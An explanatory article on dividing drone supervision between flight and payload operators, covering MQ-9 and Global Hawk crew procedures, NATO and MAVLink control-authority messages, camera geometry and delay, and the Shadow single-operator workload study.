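# Dividing the supervision of autonomous drones between a flight operator and a payload operator at separate ground stations

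## What the flight operator and the payload operator do

A drone, or uncrewed aircraft, has no pilot on board. People supervise it from a ground station, the equipment that displays the aircraft's position, condition and camera picture and sends it commands. On many flights, two people share this work. The flight operator is responsible for the aircraft's path, condition and safety. The payload operator steers the aircraft's sensor, usually a video or infrared camera but sometimes a radar or a weather instrument, and interprets its data.

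When a drone largely flies itself, the flight operator rarely steers from second to second. An autopilot follows a route, and the flight operator changes the route when weather, other traffic or the purpose of the flight requires it. Engineers call this supervisory control, which means that a person sets goals for an automatic system, monitors it and steps in when needed. For example, the flight operator may type in a new altitude and leave the climb to the autopilot. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and flight operations, describes the human's remaining work as setting the mission's aims and limits, dealing with exceptions and authorizing actions. The payload operator can work the same way, for instance by locking the camera onto a road junction and letting software hold it there while the aircraft circles.

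### Job titles and the rest of the crew

Armed forces, civil agencies and researchers have each chosen their own names for these jobs, and the names overlap. The U.S. Air Force has pilots and sensor operators. The U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft System Flight Regulations* (2006) uses the titles aircraft operator and payload operator. A 2010 revision renamed the mission commander "mission coordinator".

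| Role | Other titles | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Flight operator | Pilot, pilot in command, internal pilot, air vehicle operator (AVO), aircraft operator | Supervises the aircraft and commands its path |
| Payload operator | Sensor operator, mission payload operator (MPO), photographer (PLO), Mission Specialist | Steers the sensor and interprets its feed |
| Mission commander | Mission coordinator; at NASA, mission director | Coordinates the crew with the people the flight serves and with other air traffic |
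| Visual observer | | Watches the drone and the sky around it from the ground |
| Image analyst | | Studies the imagery, often at another site, and reports what it contains |

*Activity Theory as a Framework for Integrating UAS into the NAS* (Dolgov, Sabic and White, 2018) describes how a drone crew worked during a 56-hour test flight near an airport without a control tower in New Mexico. The mission commander, flight operator and payload operator sat together in a mobile ground station. Visual observers stood outside with an external pilot, who handled takeoff and landing together with the flight operator. When an observer saw another aircraft approaching, they radioed the mission commander. The flight operator could hear that channel but never used it to speak to the observers. The mission commander also handled the public radio frequency and told the flight operator only what they needed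 to know. During takeoff, the payload operator helped monitor the ground station, so even with a full crew, the payload operator's job included some monitoring of the aircraft.

### A surveillance flight from planning to landing

The MQ-9 Reaper, a large U.S. Air Force reconnaissance and strike drone, has both a flight operator and a payload operator in every phase of a flight. Under the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023), the flight operator who serves as pilot in command has final responsibility for the plan. That means choosing a route and altitude that give the sensors a view of the target, and settling fuel, weather limits and places to divert. The briefing also covers the sensor plan: the order of targets, the sun angle, smoke and haze, and the hours when an infrared camera loses contrast because the ground and the objects on it are at similar temperatures.

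The crew also prepares an "emergency mission," a stored route that the drone flies without commands if it loses its data connection to the ground station (a "lost link"). For example, if the satellite connection fails while the drone is circling a town, it stops circling and flies the stored route.

While the aircraft taxis, the payload operator uses the main camera turret to look for obstructions, but needs the flight operator's permission before releasing the turret from its set position. If the turret is the flight operator's only view of the taxiway, the flight operator must first stop the aircraft. The two operators select different cameras for takeoff, which software can perform. The payload operator then monitors the flight path and speaks up if the aircraft deviates from its air traffic clearance.

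A crew near the runway often launches the aircraft and hands it over to a mission crew somewhere else. A handover transfers control authority, the right to send commands to the aircraft or its payload. Before taking over, the receiving flight operator must know the state of both the aircraft and the receiving ground station. The Air Force classes handovers between launch and mission crews as a critical phase of flight, along with taxi, takeoff, landing and any flight below 2,000 feet. A qualified person must occupy the payload seat during these phases.

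Once the drone is on station, the flight operator positions it and monitors the weather. The payload operator searches, zooms and tracks, and tells the flight operator about warning messages, nearby traffic, worsening weather or high ground ahead. At least once an hour, the crew checks the engine, fuel, oil, electrical system, data link and emergency mission. Below 2,000 feet, the crew returns to a stricter routine in which each operator announces a camera change before making it and waits for the other's acknowledgement. At higher altitudes, outside the critical phases, one qualified pilot may supervise the aircraft alone, with the payload seat empty. The operators change shifts one at a time, so that someone who knows the flight is always watching.

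On the way home, the flight operator deletes waypoints from the emergency mission as the aircraft passes them, until the whole stored route lies within direct radio range of the landing crew. Software can land the aircraft, but the payload operator still monitors the approach and calls for a go-around (abandoning the landing) if the approach exceeds set limits, for example by descending steadily at more than 800 feet per minute in the last 50 feet. The payload operator then looks across at the flight operator's controls to confirm that throttle and pitch will make the aircraft climb. If the operators were in separate rooms, this check would need a camera or a shared display.

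### Four ways to seat the crew

One person often does both jobs for a small drone. Hu, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Annotated Bibliography (1997 – 2021)*, a review of staffing research for the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration, noted that commercial photography crews may split flying and photographing or combine them. Software can let one person do both jobs for several aircraft. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), one operator supervises drones that search for targets and raise an alert when they detect a possible one. The operator can examine the target and fly the drone by hand using its enlarged camera view, which replaces the map in the middle of the screen.

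The MQ-9 arrangement has two consoles side by side. The flight operator normally takes the left seat, though either console can fly the aircraft. A shared ground station can hold more people. *NASA Flight Operations of Ikhana and Global Hawk* (Posada, 2009) described a mobile ground station with a dual pilot console, six workstations for engineers and scientists, overhead displays and an intercom throughout. People seated together can point at a screen, overhear a radio call or notice that a colleague has gone quiet.

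NASA's Global Hawk Operations Center in California put the two jobs in separate rooms. The Global Hawk is a jet-powered drone with a 116-foot wingspan that can stay up for a day or more, and NASA began using it for Earth science in 2010. The floor plan that NASA (2017) published has a flight operations room with positions for a pilot, co-pilot, mission director, center operator and range safety officer. Next to it is a payload operations room with 14 workstations. NASA (2014), explaining its hurricane flights, called them a "cockpit" room and a payload room, and put about ten people in the payload room against three in the cockpit. In effect a whole team did the payload operator's job. Four to six scientists ran the instruments over a 24-hour flight, six to nine more decided where to sample the storm, and a payload manager coordinated them with the flight side. (The Air Force has a Global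 Hawk Operations Center too, but that one is a squadron office supporting crews who fly from other stations.)

*NASA Global Hawk pilots face challenges flying hurricane missions* (Hagenauer, 2012) describes how NASA planned to extend the arrangement across the country for the 2012 hurricane season. Flight operators in Virginia would launch the aircraft and, at about 30,000 feet, hand it over by telephone to flight operators in California, who would cross-check the data links and take responsibility. The scientists would stay in Virginia and monitor the data from their instruments as it arrived. If they wanted a different course, their payload manager would send the request to the mission director, who sat with the flight operators in the California control room, and a flight operator would enter the new heading, speed or altitude.

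A separated crew works in different rooms or at different sites. Its members cannot see each other or each other's screens, so they coordinate through voice, text or shared displays. Distance matters less than how many people a request passes through and how long that takes. A one-minute delay may cause a camera crew to lose a car it is following, but it matters little when the target is a storm several hundred miles wide.

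### Why crews split the work

The most direct reason for having two operators is that one person's attention is limited. A payload operator following someone through trees may have to watch a single picture for minutes at a time, and meanwhile somebody else has to notice a falling oil pressure or answer a controller. Automation does not remove the problem, because monitoring is also work. According to *Assessment of the mental workload of trainee pilots of remotely operated aircraft*, automated and remotely operated vehicles have lowered operators' physical workload but sharply raised their mental workload.

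Planners often measure how busy operators are by their utilization, the share of a period they spend on tasks. A flight operator who spends 15 minutes of an hour on checks, radio calls and route changes has a utilization of 25 percent. This low hourly average does not show that the same person could also operate the camera, because an engine warning, a radio call and a moving target can all arrive in the same minute.

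The two jobs also require different skills and licensing. Only qualified pilots, or students under an instructor pilot, may fly the MQ-9, and firing its laser requires a sensor operator who is qualified or in upgrade training. The U.S. Air Force's *AFMAN11-2RQ-4V2* (2024) contains separate criteria for grading how Global Hawk pilots and sensor operators handle emergencies. In SLDinfo's *What's it Like to Fly an MQ-9?* (2025), a captain flies the aircraft and a senior airman runs the sensors, so the division can follow rank as well as training. Dividing the jobs also lets an atmospheric scientist operate a laser instrument without first becoming a pilot.

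In NASA's payload room, the researchers who depended on the instruments read the data themselves, so they could judge immediately whether another pass through the storm was worth the fuel. A crew can do without a payload operator when nobody needs to steer a sensor. Under the U.S. Air Force's *E/RQ-4 Operations Procedures* (2019), the minimum Global Hawk crew is one pilot, and a sensor operator joins when the sensors need monitoring or control or when the pilot in command wants one. The version that carries communications relay equipment instead of cameras flies without a sensor operator.

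### What the split costs

The flight operator and the payload operator have to communicate, which takes time and can lead to misunderstandings. A single operator who wants a better angle on a building can just move the aircraft, but a payload operator has to describe the angle to the flight operator, wait for them to finish their current task, and check that the aircraft turns correctly.

A less obvious drawback of dividing the work is that the two operators form different pictures of the flight. Situation awareness means noticing what matters in a situation, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. These are the three levels of a model by the engineer Mica Endsley, which *Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness* also uses. For example, a flight operator with situation awareness sees the fuel dropping faster than planned, recognizes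 a headwind and works out that the drone will not reach its home runway. Remote crews have fewer cues than pilots in a cockpit. Hagenauer reported that Global Hawk pilots cannot smell fuel, hear the engine start or feel the aircraft move, and depend on displays to monitor its condition.

Awareness of the aircraft and awareness of the task can also change separately. *FleetScape* (2026) measured both in pilots supervising fleets of inspection drones. With more than five drones, pilots' awareness of drone status fell at all three levels, while the results for their awareness of mission progress were mixed. Each pilot in that experiment had to track both. In a split crew, each operator tends to track only one, so someone has to give each operator the information they lack.

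Common ground helps the two operators pass information across quickly. It consists of what crew members know, and know that the others know, about the aircraft, the scene and the task. If the payload operator says "the truck by the gate" and the flight operator's map has three gates, they lack common ground until they settle which gate they mean. To prevent such confusion, the U.S. Air Force asks Global Hawk units to put the same map overlays on both operators' workstations. The MQ-9 takeoff rule, by contrast, requires different cameras so that a second view is already on screen if one fails or misleads. A crew needs both a shared map to refer to when talking and a separate view for checking.

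Colleagues can also misjudge each other's workload. *Evaluation of the Display of Cognitive State Feedback*, a study of two-pilot crews in ordinary aircraft, points out that a pilot may fail to notice that the other is overloaded, because busy pilots are worse at monitoring their colleagues. Those pilots sit next to each other, while a separated crew has only voice or text to go by. Experiments would be needed to show how much this harms performance.

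Long quiet stretches cause a different problem, the vigilance decrement, in which a person gets worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch. A payload operator may spot a life jacket in the first ten minutes of sea video and miss an identical one in the second hour. Flight operators face a version of this too. Hu and colleagues concluded that automation turns the pilot's role from active to passive, and *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, on people who oversee autonomous vehicles from a distance, warns that a shift with few interventions may reduce vigilance. Rotating people through the seats, as the crew of the 56-hour flight did, gives each of them a rest but requires a briefing at every change.

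Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automatic system's output, or lack of output, without enough checking. For example, a payload operator might skip a hillside because the detection software has marked nothing there. A second person helps only by checking the aircraft or the picture independently, as the MQ-9's payload operator must do when watching the descent rate during an automatic landing.

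## How standards and software separate control of the aircraft from control of the camera

When one station flies a drone and another steers its camera, the drone's software must distinguish commands for the aircraft from commands for the camera and keep track of which station may send which. Ground stations built for a single operator do not need this. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) describes ground station programs, such as QGroundControl and DJI GO, that let an operator plan a route, fly the aircraft and control its camera.

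Armed forces wanted to borrow each other's drones, which gave them a reason, largely unrelated to workload, to separate flight commands from camera commands. Each country had bought aircraft, data links and ground stations that worked only with one another, so a unit on the ground might be unable to use an ally's drone circling overhead. NATO addressed this in STANAG 4586, an agreement among its members on standard messages between ground stations and drones. The third edition, described here, dates from November 2012, according to EverySpec's *STANAG 4586 Rev. 2012* (2012). GlobalSpec, another catalogue of standards, lists a later version from April 2017.

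The design has two main pieces of software. A common core runs in every ground station and uses the same messages for every aircraft. A module written for each type of aircraft translates those messages into the formats its autopilot and camera use. The module can run on the aircraft, on the ground or partly on each, and it doesn't have to be in the same place as the core. A payload operator can therefore work in another building or country if the network can carry the messages.

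### NATO's five levels

NATO sorts what a station may do into five "levels of interoperability".

| Level | What the station can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive sensor data indirectly | A headquarters watches video that a ground station forwards |
| 2 | Receive sensor data directly from the aircraft | A patrol watches the video on its own receiver |
| 3 | Control and monitor the payload | A payload operator pans and zooms the camera |
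| 4 | Control and monitor the aircraft, except for launch and recovery | A flight operator changes the route |
| 5 | Control and monitor launch and recovery | A crew near the runway lands the aircraft |

Each interoperability level originally included the one below it. In FAS's *Interoperability Levels*, an early briefing slide, Level 4 means Level 3 plus control of the aircraft. That scheme already allowed a station to control only the payload, but any station that flew the aircraft also controlled the camera by definition.

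In the third edition, Level 3 (control of the payload) and Level 4 (control of the aircraft) are independent, so a station can hold either one alone. A flight operator's station needs only Level 4 when somebody else controls the camera. The payload operator's station holds only Level 3, so it can command the camera to zoom but cannot command the aircraft to climb. A station that does both jobs holds both levels.

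NATO also divides authority more finely than the table shows. Each payload has its own number, so a drone with a camera and a radar can take camera commands from one station and radar commands from another. Levels 3 to 5 can also be limited to monitoring, so that a station at Level 4, for example, receives the aircraft's data but cannot change its route.

Level 5 is less standardized than the others. Launching a drone from a catapult has little in common with taxiing one to a runway, so NATO defined no standard messages for the complicated parts. Each manufacturer supplies its own controls and displays for those parts, which the common ground station shows much as a browser shows a web page.

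### What the payload operator's station receives

The payload operator's software needs the aircraft's position and tilt to work out which building is in the middle of the camera's picture. NATO therefore put the aircraft's position and motion in a separate group of messages that payload-only stations receive. The group also includes the aircraft's previous, current and next waypoints, so the payload operator can tell when the aircraft is about to turn.

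The engine's condition and the autopilot's operating mode belong to a different group, which starts at Level 4. A Level 3 station receives reports on other onboard systems only if they concern the payload. A payload operator with only Level 3 access could therefore know that the aircraft will turn north in a minute but not that its engine is losing power, and could not do an MQ-9 crew's hourly check of the engine, fuel and electrical system. Adding monitor-only access at Level 4 would supply much of the missing data without letting the payload operator fly the aircraft. That seems the better default for a separated crew.

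NATO leaves crew procedures and operators' skills to its members. The messages it defines connect stations to the aircraft. None lets a payload operator ask a flight operator for a left turn, so the crew needs a radio, an intercom or a chat window to make that request.

### How a station takes control under the NATO standard

A station first sends an authorization request that identifies the aircraft, the level, the payload if there is one, and whether the request is for monitoring or control. The request also specifies whether the station is asking for control, overriding the current holder or giving control up. The translating module replies with the access it has granted. If another station already has control, the module refuses an ordinary request but accepts an override.

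NATO lets the station that controls the aircraft take over a payload by requesting it, without the payload operator's agreement. If station A is flying a drone and station B is steering its camera, A can take the camera from B, but a request from station C is refused. This priority helps if the flight operator's own forward camera fails on the way home, because they can take the main camera to look for the runway. It also means that a payload operator can lose the camera while following someone through a crowd.

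A station can take control of the aircraft itself without the current holder's consent only by asserting an override. If the holder also asserts an override, it keeps control.

Each station on the network can read the module's replies to other stations and use them to determine who controls what. NATO permits this monitoring but does not require it. If a station does not display this information, the payload operator might notice only that the camera has stopped responding, as it would with a broken motor or a poor connection.

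The authorization request has no field for the position of the receiving station's levers, so software can confirm that the right station has control without checking that its levers are set safely. Mismatched levers during a transfer of control contributed to the 2006 crash of a Predator B at Nogales.

### MAVLink's gimbal manager

Many small civilian drones use MAVLink, an open set of messages for communication between drones, ground stations and onboard equipment. Their cameras usually hang from a gimbal, a motorized mount that turns the camera and keeps it steady. The same gimbal may receive commands from several sources, including a flight operator, a payload operator and a preplanned mission. MAVLink therefore uses a gimbal manager, which robobe's *gimbal control* defines as software that sorts out conflicting commands from different sources.

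The gimbal manager relays commands from the ground stations to the gimbal's motors. According to MAVLink's *Gimbal Protocol (v2)*, if a gimbal cannot communicate through MAVLink itself, the autopilot should run the manager and give the gimbal a number from 1 to 6. A payload operator's station then sends the desired angle to the manager, which moves the gimbal. A comment in the MAVLink code library that PX4BuildBot posted warns that the gimbal itself must never react to the command for setting the angle.

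A separate command sets which station has primary control of the gimbal and which has secondary control. It names the new holder without requiring the old holder to agree. ArduPilot's *Control a Gimbal / Camera Mount*, the guide for a widely used autopilot, marks this command as optional. A station can apparently point the camera without claiming it first, so two operators who both skip the command may pull the camera in different directions. A crew that wants a dedicated payload operator should add claiming the gimbal to its checklist.

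MAVLink makes it easy to identify who holds control of the camera. The gimbal manager broadcasts its status about five times a second, and the message definition published by ROS, a robotics software project, includes the identification numbers of the primary and secondary holders, with zero meaning that nobody has control. QGroundControl's *GimbalController 8cc source* compares the primary holder's numbers with the station's own to determine whether its operator or someone else has the camera.

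### Asking for control of the whole drone

MAVLink treats control of the whole drone separately from control of the gimbal. In its older scheme, a station sends a message to request or release control, and the message has no option for requesting the camera alone. The drone can accept the request or refuse it, either because of a problem with the passkey or because another station already has control.

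A newer pair of messages lets a ground station ask for the current flight operator's consent to take control. If that operator has allowed takeovers in advance, the autopilot gives control to the next station that requests it. Otherwise the autopilot refuses and forwards the request to the operator, who can release the drone, allow the takeover or do nothing. The autopilot regularly broadcasts which station is in control, so the others can follow the change. The documentation also tells the two pilots to arrange a safe handover between themselves, since the messages transfer authority but contain no information about fuel, weather or traffic.

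A station can also request control of a single component instead of the whole drone, if that component supports it. A camera could then have its own controlling station, much as a payload does at NATO's Level 3, and broadcast that station's identity.

Developers are still working out how autopilots and ground stations should use these messages. In *development.xml*, a proposal for ArduPilot, peterbarker doubted that the messages were fit for purpose. One concern was that only one station at a time should be able to stream position commands to a drone. If one station streams a position to the north and another a position to the south, the aircraft cannot sensibly obey both.

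*Multi GCS update* (Davidsastresas, June 2026) proposes changes to QGroundControl that give one primary station exclusive manual control but let secondary stations send other commands and upload missions. The changes also add a panel for requesting and releasing control. Davidsastresas tested them in simulation with four copies of QGroundControl connected to a drone.

This arrangement separates manual steering from all other functions, rather than control of the aircraft from control of the camera. A payload operator at a secondary station could not steer the drone by hand but could upload a new route, which matters more on a drone that largely flies itself. A crew using this arrangement for split supervision would need a rule that only the flight operator uploads missions, or a further restriction in the software.

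DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones, divides control in a way closer to NATO's. Its Cloud API, an interface for operating drones over the internet from an automatic dock, has one command for taking flight authority and another for taking authority over a particular payload. Both commands have "grab" in their names, which suggests that a station can take authority without the current holder's consent. The drone's status data show who controls the aircraft and each payload. The operator chooses in advance whether the aircraft will hover, land or return home if the link is lost.

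### Watching a flight without commanding it

Some people need the aircraft's data but no authority over the aircraft or its camera. GroundWatch, a NASA program for research flights with autonomous drones, is an example of what they might have on screen. It covers preparation, flight and the period after landing (Turner, Quach and colleagues, *GroundWatch*, 2025).

Before takeoff, the user can check the weather, expected radio interference, battery predictions and the risk to people on the ground. The user can also edit a flight plan, confirm the flight number and batteries, and choose files for GroundWatch to upload to the drone.

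Its in-flight panel has a live map and a status bar. The status bar covers the state of the aircraft (including the autopilot's mode), power, motors, the data link, navigation, whether the drone is staying within its airspace, other air traffic, weather and the population density below. Turner and colleagues' chapter on the panel has sections on these displays but none on flight commands or a camera picture, so the panel's documented role during flight is monitoring. The nearest NATO equivalent is monitor-only access at Level 4.

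A payload operator at another site could use a display like this beside the camera picture. If the flight operator refuses a request to move closer to a building, the payload operator might see that the aircraft is near the edge of its permitted airspace or that its data link is weakening, without having to interrupt the flight operator to ask why.

### When the data link fails

Rules about which station has authority stop mattering when no station can reach the aircraft. NATO expects planners to choose before the flight how the drone will respond to losing contact, as the U.S. Air Force does with the MQ-9's emergency mission. How the aircraft carries out that response depends on its type.

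Penn State's *The Command and Control Element* describes what the Yamaha RMAX, a small uncrewed helicopter, does when it loses contact with the ground station. The helicopter starts a timer when it detects the loss. The operator sets the timer beforehand, typically to five seconds, so that a brief interruption does not end the flight. When the time runs out, the helicopter flies to a preset waypoint at a preset altitude, lands and switches off its rotors.

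A payload operator following a lost hiker cannot influence this routine once it begins. If they know the stored route, they can at least estimate what the camera will pass over and when someone should search the area again.

NATO's design allows aircraft commands, camera commands and imagery to travel over separate data links, so a crew can lose one link and keep the others. The picture could freeze while the flight operator still has full control, or the payload operator could still have a clear picture after the flight operator has lost control. Each station needs to show which link has failed, because otherwise one operator may describe the flight as normal while the other describes it as an emergency. NATO recommends that the station flying the aircraft also control at least one of the aircraft's data terminals, so that a payload operator cannot leave the flight operator without a connection.

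### Why the two jobs still depend on each other

The two operators' tasks are still linked when their commands are separate, because the camera is attached to the aircraft. The payload operator can turn the camera, but a wing can block its view, and some views require the aircraft to move.

Turning a drone toward a target to see it better can block the camera's view. For example, suppose a drone with a camera under its belly is flying 1,000 m above the ground, and a truck is directly to its left at a slant range (straight-line distance from the camera) of 3,000 m. The truck is about 19.5 degrees below the horizon. If the drone banks 25 degrees to the left, the truck is then 5.5 degrees above the plane of the wings, and the drone's own body blocks the view.

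A gentler turn avoids the problem. At a bank of 15 degrees, the truck stays 4.5 degrees below the plane of the wings, where the camera can see it if nothing else is in the way. But the turn is wider. The radius of a level turn is *v*² / (*g* tan *φ*), where *v* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration of gravity and *φ* is the bank angle. At 50 m/s, the radius grows from about 550 m to about 950 m, which may take the aircraft over a hill or outside its permitted airspace. The payload operator knows which view is worth having and the flight operator knows what problems the wider turn would cause, so neither can choose the turn alone.

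Other views require a new route. A camera east of a warehouse cannot show a sign on its western wall at any zoom setting. The payload operator has to ask for a pass on the western side, preferably saying how soon it is needed and how long it should last, so that the flight operator can plan it around fuel and traffic.

### What a short delay does to a close-up

Delay makes this cooperation harder, especially when the camera is zoomed in. The width of the scene across the line of sight is 2*R* tan(*θ*/2), where *R* is the slant range and *θ* is the camera's field of view, the angle the picture spans. At 3,000 m, a 2-degree field of view covers about 105 m. If the view moves sideways over the ground at 30 m/s, it crosses that distance in about 3.5 seconds.

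If the payload operator's correction reaches the camera 1.5 seconds after the scene changes, the view moves 45 m during the delay. A parked car that was in the center of the picture, about 52 m from the edge, is now about 7 m from it. If the operator steers by the delayed picture and stops turning the camera when the car looks centered, the camera will already have turned too far.

Zooming out to 4 degrees doubles the width of the scene to about 210 m, so the same 45 m error takes up roughly a fifth of the picture. The car also appears half as wide, which may make it impossible to identify. Zooming in to 1 degree narrows the scene to about 52 m, and a centered car leaves the picture in less than a second.

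NATO's time limits reflect the need for the camera to respond quickly. A ground station's common software must pass on a command to steer the payload within 0.2 seconds, compared with one second for a command to steer the aircraft. An aircraft flying at 30 m/s travels 6 m and 30 m in those times. The limits cover only the time from the operator's input to the message leaving that software. The radio or satellite link, the camera's motors and the returning video add further delay, so a station can meet the limits and still be slow to use.

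Automation helps by making the fast corrections on the aircraft. ArduPilot has a command that points the gimbal at a fixed location, so the payload operator does not have to counter the aircraft's movement by hand. The operator's delay then affects the choice of a new location more than the steadiness of the picture. However, the command does not track a car that drives away or move a wing that blocks the camera's view.

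Requests to the flight operator are slower than any of these commands. If the payload operator takes five seconds to describe a turn and the flight operator takes another fifteen to check the map and enter it, an aircraft flying at 50 m/s travels a kilometer in that time. The turn may then give the wrong view.

NATO's standard includes a flight mode, "Slave to Sensor", that could shorten this exchange. The name implies that the aircraft's path follows the camera's aim, though NATO leaves the details to each manufacturer. Only a station with control of the aircraft can select the mode, so the flight operator could approve it once, within limits on altitude and area, instead of entering every turn. The payload operator would then in effect choose where the aircraft goes, while the flight operator watched terrain, traffic and the fuel level. The idea of letting camera requests determine the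 flight path also appears in a workload study of the U.S. Army's Shadow drone.

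## The US Army Shadow: a workload study that proposed merging the two jobs

The RQ-7 Shadow was a catapult-launched reconnaissance drone that the U.S. Army flew in Iraq and Afghanistan to send live video to commanders on the ground. *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment* (Wickens, Dixon and Chang, 2003) described the Shadow's two-person crew. The payload operator worked the camera, reported targets to mission command, and told the flight operator which path would give a better view.

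The Army planned to give both jobs to one person, who would eventually control several vehicles. Wickens and Dixon (2002) explained in *Workload Demands of Remotely Piloted Vehicle Supervision and Control* that the Army planned this because it wanted more drones in the air but had a limited number of trained operators, and each drone required two. The plan had a precedent in the 1980s, when Boeing persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration that automation would let two people instead of three fly a large jet without a heavier workload.

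In *Shadow TUAV Single Operator Consolidation*, Cummings, Marquez and Visser (2007) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked out how the Army might likewise merge the Shadow's two operator jobs. They redesigned several of the drone's displays. In an appendix, Patrick Laney and Cummings estimated how busy each operator was and how busy one person doing both jobs would be.

### How Laney and Cummings estimated workload

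Laney and Cummings broke each job into tasks and arranged them in flowcharts that followed a mission from start to finish. Their data came from interviews, checklists and observation. Operators and instructors, including a recent Iraq veteran with several hundred hours of experience, reviewed the flowcharts twice. Laney and Cummings then calculated each operator's utilization, or share of time spent on tasks, in each phase of the mission.

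The mission had four phases. Preflight ended at launch. The "enroute" phase covered flying out, traveling between targets and recovering the aircraft. The mission phase covered searching for a target and then tracking it. Postflight began after landing. Nobody was overloaded before launch or after landing, so Laney and Cummings concentrated on search and tracking.

The baseline mission lasted eight hours, with two Shadows flying four hours each, one after the other. The crew investigated five targets, spending about 20 minutes searching for each and 30 minutes tracking it. The operators interviewed for the study were reluctant to call any mission typical, but accepted this sequence of tasks. In a harder scenario, the crew used less reliable coordinates to search for a mortar team and found it after about 40 minutes. In an emergency scenario, the engine failed at one of three heights.

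Laney and Cummings held that an operator should be busy for no more than 70 percent of any working period. They took this limit from earlier research on supervisory control, including an analysis of air traffic controllers' work as a queue. The limit is well below 100 percent because tasks wait longer as the operator gets busier. In the simplest queue, where tasks arrive at random and one person handles them in turn, the average wait is *S* × *u* / (1 − *u*), where *S* is the average length of a task and *u* is the utilization. If tasks take 10 seconds on average, a new one waits about 23 seconds at 70 percent utilization and 90 seconds at 90 percent.

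The ceiling is therefore a rule of thumb from other jobs that nobody had measured on Shadow crews. It suits radio calls and route changes better than camera work, because following a moving car is one long task rather than a series of short ones.

### A busy payload operator and an idle flight operator

The table gives the results for the existing crew, with a last column that adds the two operators' loads.

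| Situation | Flight operator | Payload operator | Both jobs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline search | 8.9% | 84.8% | 93.7% |
| Baseline tracking | 16.4% | 83.6% | 100% |
| Mortar team, search | 7.1% | 90.2% | 97.3% |
| Mortar team, tracking | 29.7% | 70.3% | 100% |
| Engine failure at 1,500 ft | 89% | 22% | 111% |
| Engine failure at 2,000 ft | 67% | 44% | 111% |
| Engine failure at 3,000 ft | 33% | 22% | 55% |

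In a 20-minute search, the flight operator was busy for less than two minutes. The payload operator was above the 70 percent ceiling in both search and tracking.

This imbalance doesn't show up in averages over the whole mission. Across the eight hours, the flight operator's own tasks took up 13 percent of the time, the payload operator's 29 percent, and tasks that either could do 23 percent. One person doing everything would be busy 65 percent of the time on average, which is under the ceiling, but would have almost no spare time whenever there was a target to find or follow.

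The figures probably understate how busy the flight operator was. Cummings and colleagues described that person as dedicated to monitoring the aircraft's health and status, which must take more than two minutes in twenty. The low figure seems to include mainly the moments when the flight operator did something, such as adjusting the aircraft's settings.

The tracking figures are also odd because both pairs add up to exactly 100 percent. Laney and Cummings may have divided the tracking time between the two jobs instead of timing each job separately. If so, they would have counted the payload operator as free whenever the flight operator was adjusting the aircraft, and the real camera load could have been higher.

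An engine failure reverses the imbalance. At 1,500 feet, the flight operator has little time to complete the emergency checklist and is busy 89 percent of the time, while the payload operator mainly has to stow the camera. Above 2,000 feet, the payload operator may also help choose a parachute landing site. Laney and Cummings did not regard emergencies as an obstacle to merging the jobs. They learned in interviews that no Shadow crew had ever continued a mission after an emergency, so a single operator would have no camera work left.

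### Why the flight operator could not take some of the camera work

Laney and Cummings considered giving the flight operator part of the payload operator's work but rejected the idea. Most of the payload operator's load came from moving the camera and searching the picture, and they argued that one person has to do both to keep track of the scene. If the flight operator moved the camera, the payload operator would have to describe every movement while watching the picture. Saying "left a bit, now stop, back toward the road" takes longer than moving the camera, and a truck they were following may have left the picture by then.

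This is a good argument against splitting camera movement from searching, but Laney and Cummings went further and concluded that none of the payload operator's tasks could go to another person. Some of the work seems easier to separate. A flight operator with a copy of the video could note a vehicle's coordinates or record which streets the camera has covered, without controlling the camera. Laney and Cummings proposed software to record the streets, so they evidently thought something other than the payload operator could do it.

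### Replacing the second person with automation

Since the payload operator was already too busy, Laney and Cummings had to reduce the camera work before one person could take on both jobs. They made eight main proposals and guessed how much work each would save.

| Proposal | Purpose | Guessed saving |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable target lock | Keep the camera on a target, even if something briefly hides it | 50% of payload operator's load |
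| Infrared flash locator | Highlight gunfire in the picture | 25% of payload operator's load |
| Altitude and angle advice | Show where the aircraft would get the best view | 10% of payload operator's load |
| Camera-driven flight | Fly the path that suits the chosen camera view | 5% of payload operator's load |
| Search history | Show where the camera has already looked | 5% of payload operator's load |
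| Overlays | Show airspace restrictions and how targets should look in infrared | 5% of payload operator's load |
| Navigation toolbar | Set waypoints by clicking on the map | 25% of flight operator's load |
| Health monitoring | Warn of impending failures and collisions | 10% of flight operator's load |

They based their guesses about the savings on their own observations. They considered the guesses conservative but wrote that further research should quantify the savings. Visser drew the display designs in Adobe Illustrator, and the team left building and testing them to future work.

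Camera-driven flight would change the relationship between the two jobs most. On the existing Shadow, a turn could swing the camera off its target. Under the proposal, the payload operator would choose a view, and the autopilot would fly the best path for it while avoiding obstacles. If the view required a maneuver the aircraft could not or should not make, the display would show what the restriction was and how to get around it.

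Cummings and colleagues also sketched a planning tool for circling a target. The operator draws a box around the area of interest and specifies how closely the camera needs to see it. Software works out where the aircraft could circle, based on the target, the sun's direction, fuel and the limits of the aircraft and camera. It colors the better positions green and the worse ones orange, and suggests a path. The operator sees the whole range of positions as well as the suggested path, so they can choose another if, for example, a new airspace restriction rules it out.

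Camera-driven flight would remove many of the payload operator's requests to the flight operator, but Laney and Cummings left communication out of their calculations, so they did not count those requests as work. This is probably why they found a saving of only 5 percent. The saving for a two-person crew could be larger.

### How the two loads became one

After applying the savings, Laney and Cummings predicted that a single operator would be busy 60.4 percent of the time in search and 44.0 percent in tracking. Both numbers are simple sums of the two operators' reduced loads:

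- Search: 5.8 + 54.6 = 60.4 percent
- Tracking: 10.6 + 33.4 = 44.0 percent

The predictions for engine failures are also sums of the flying and camera workloads. At 1,500 feet, for example, 67 percent for flying plus 22 percent for the camera gives 89 percent, the same as the flight operator's load before any automation. The improvements to the flight displays would only offset the workload added by the camera tasks.

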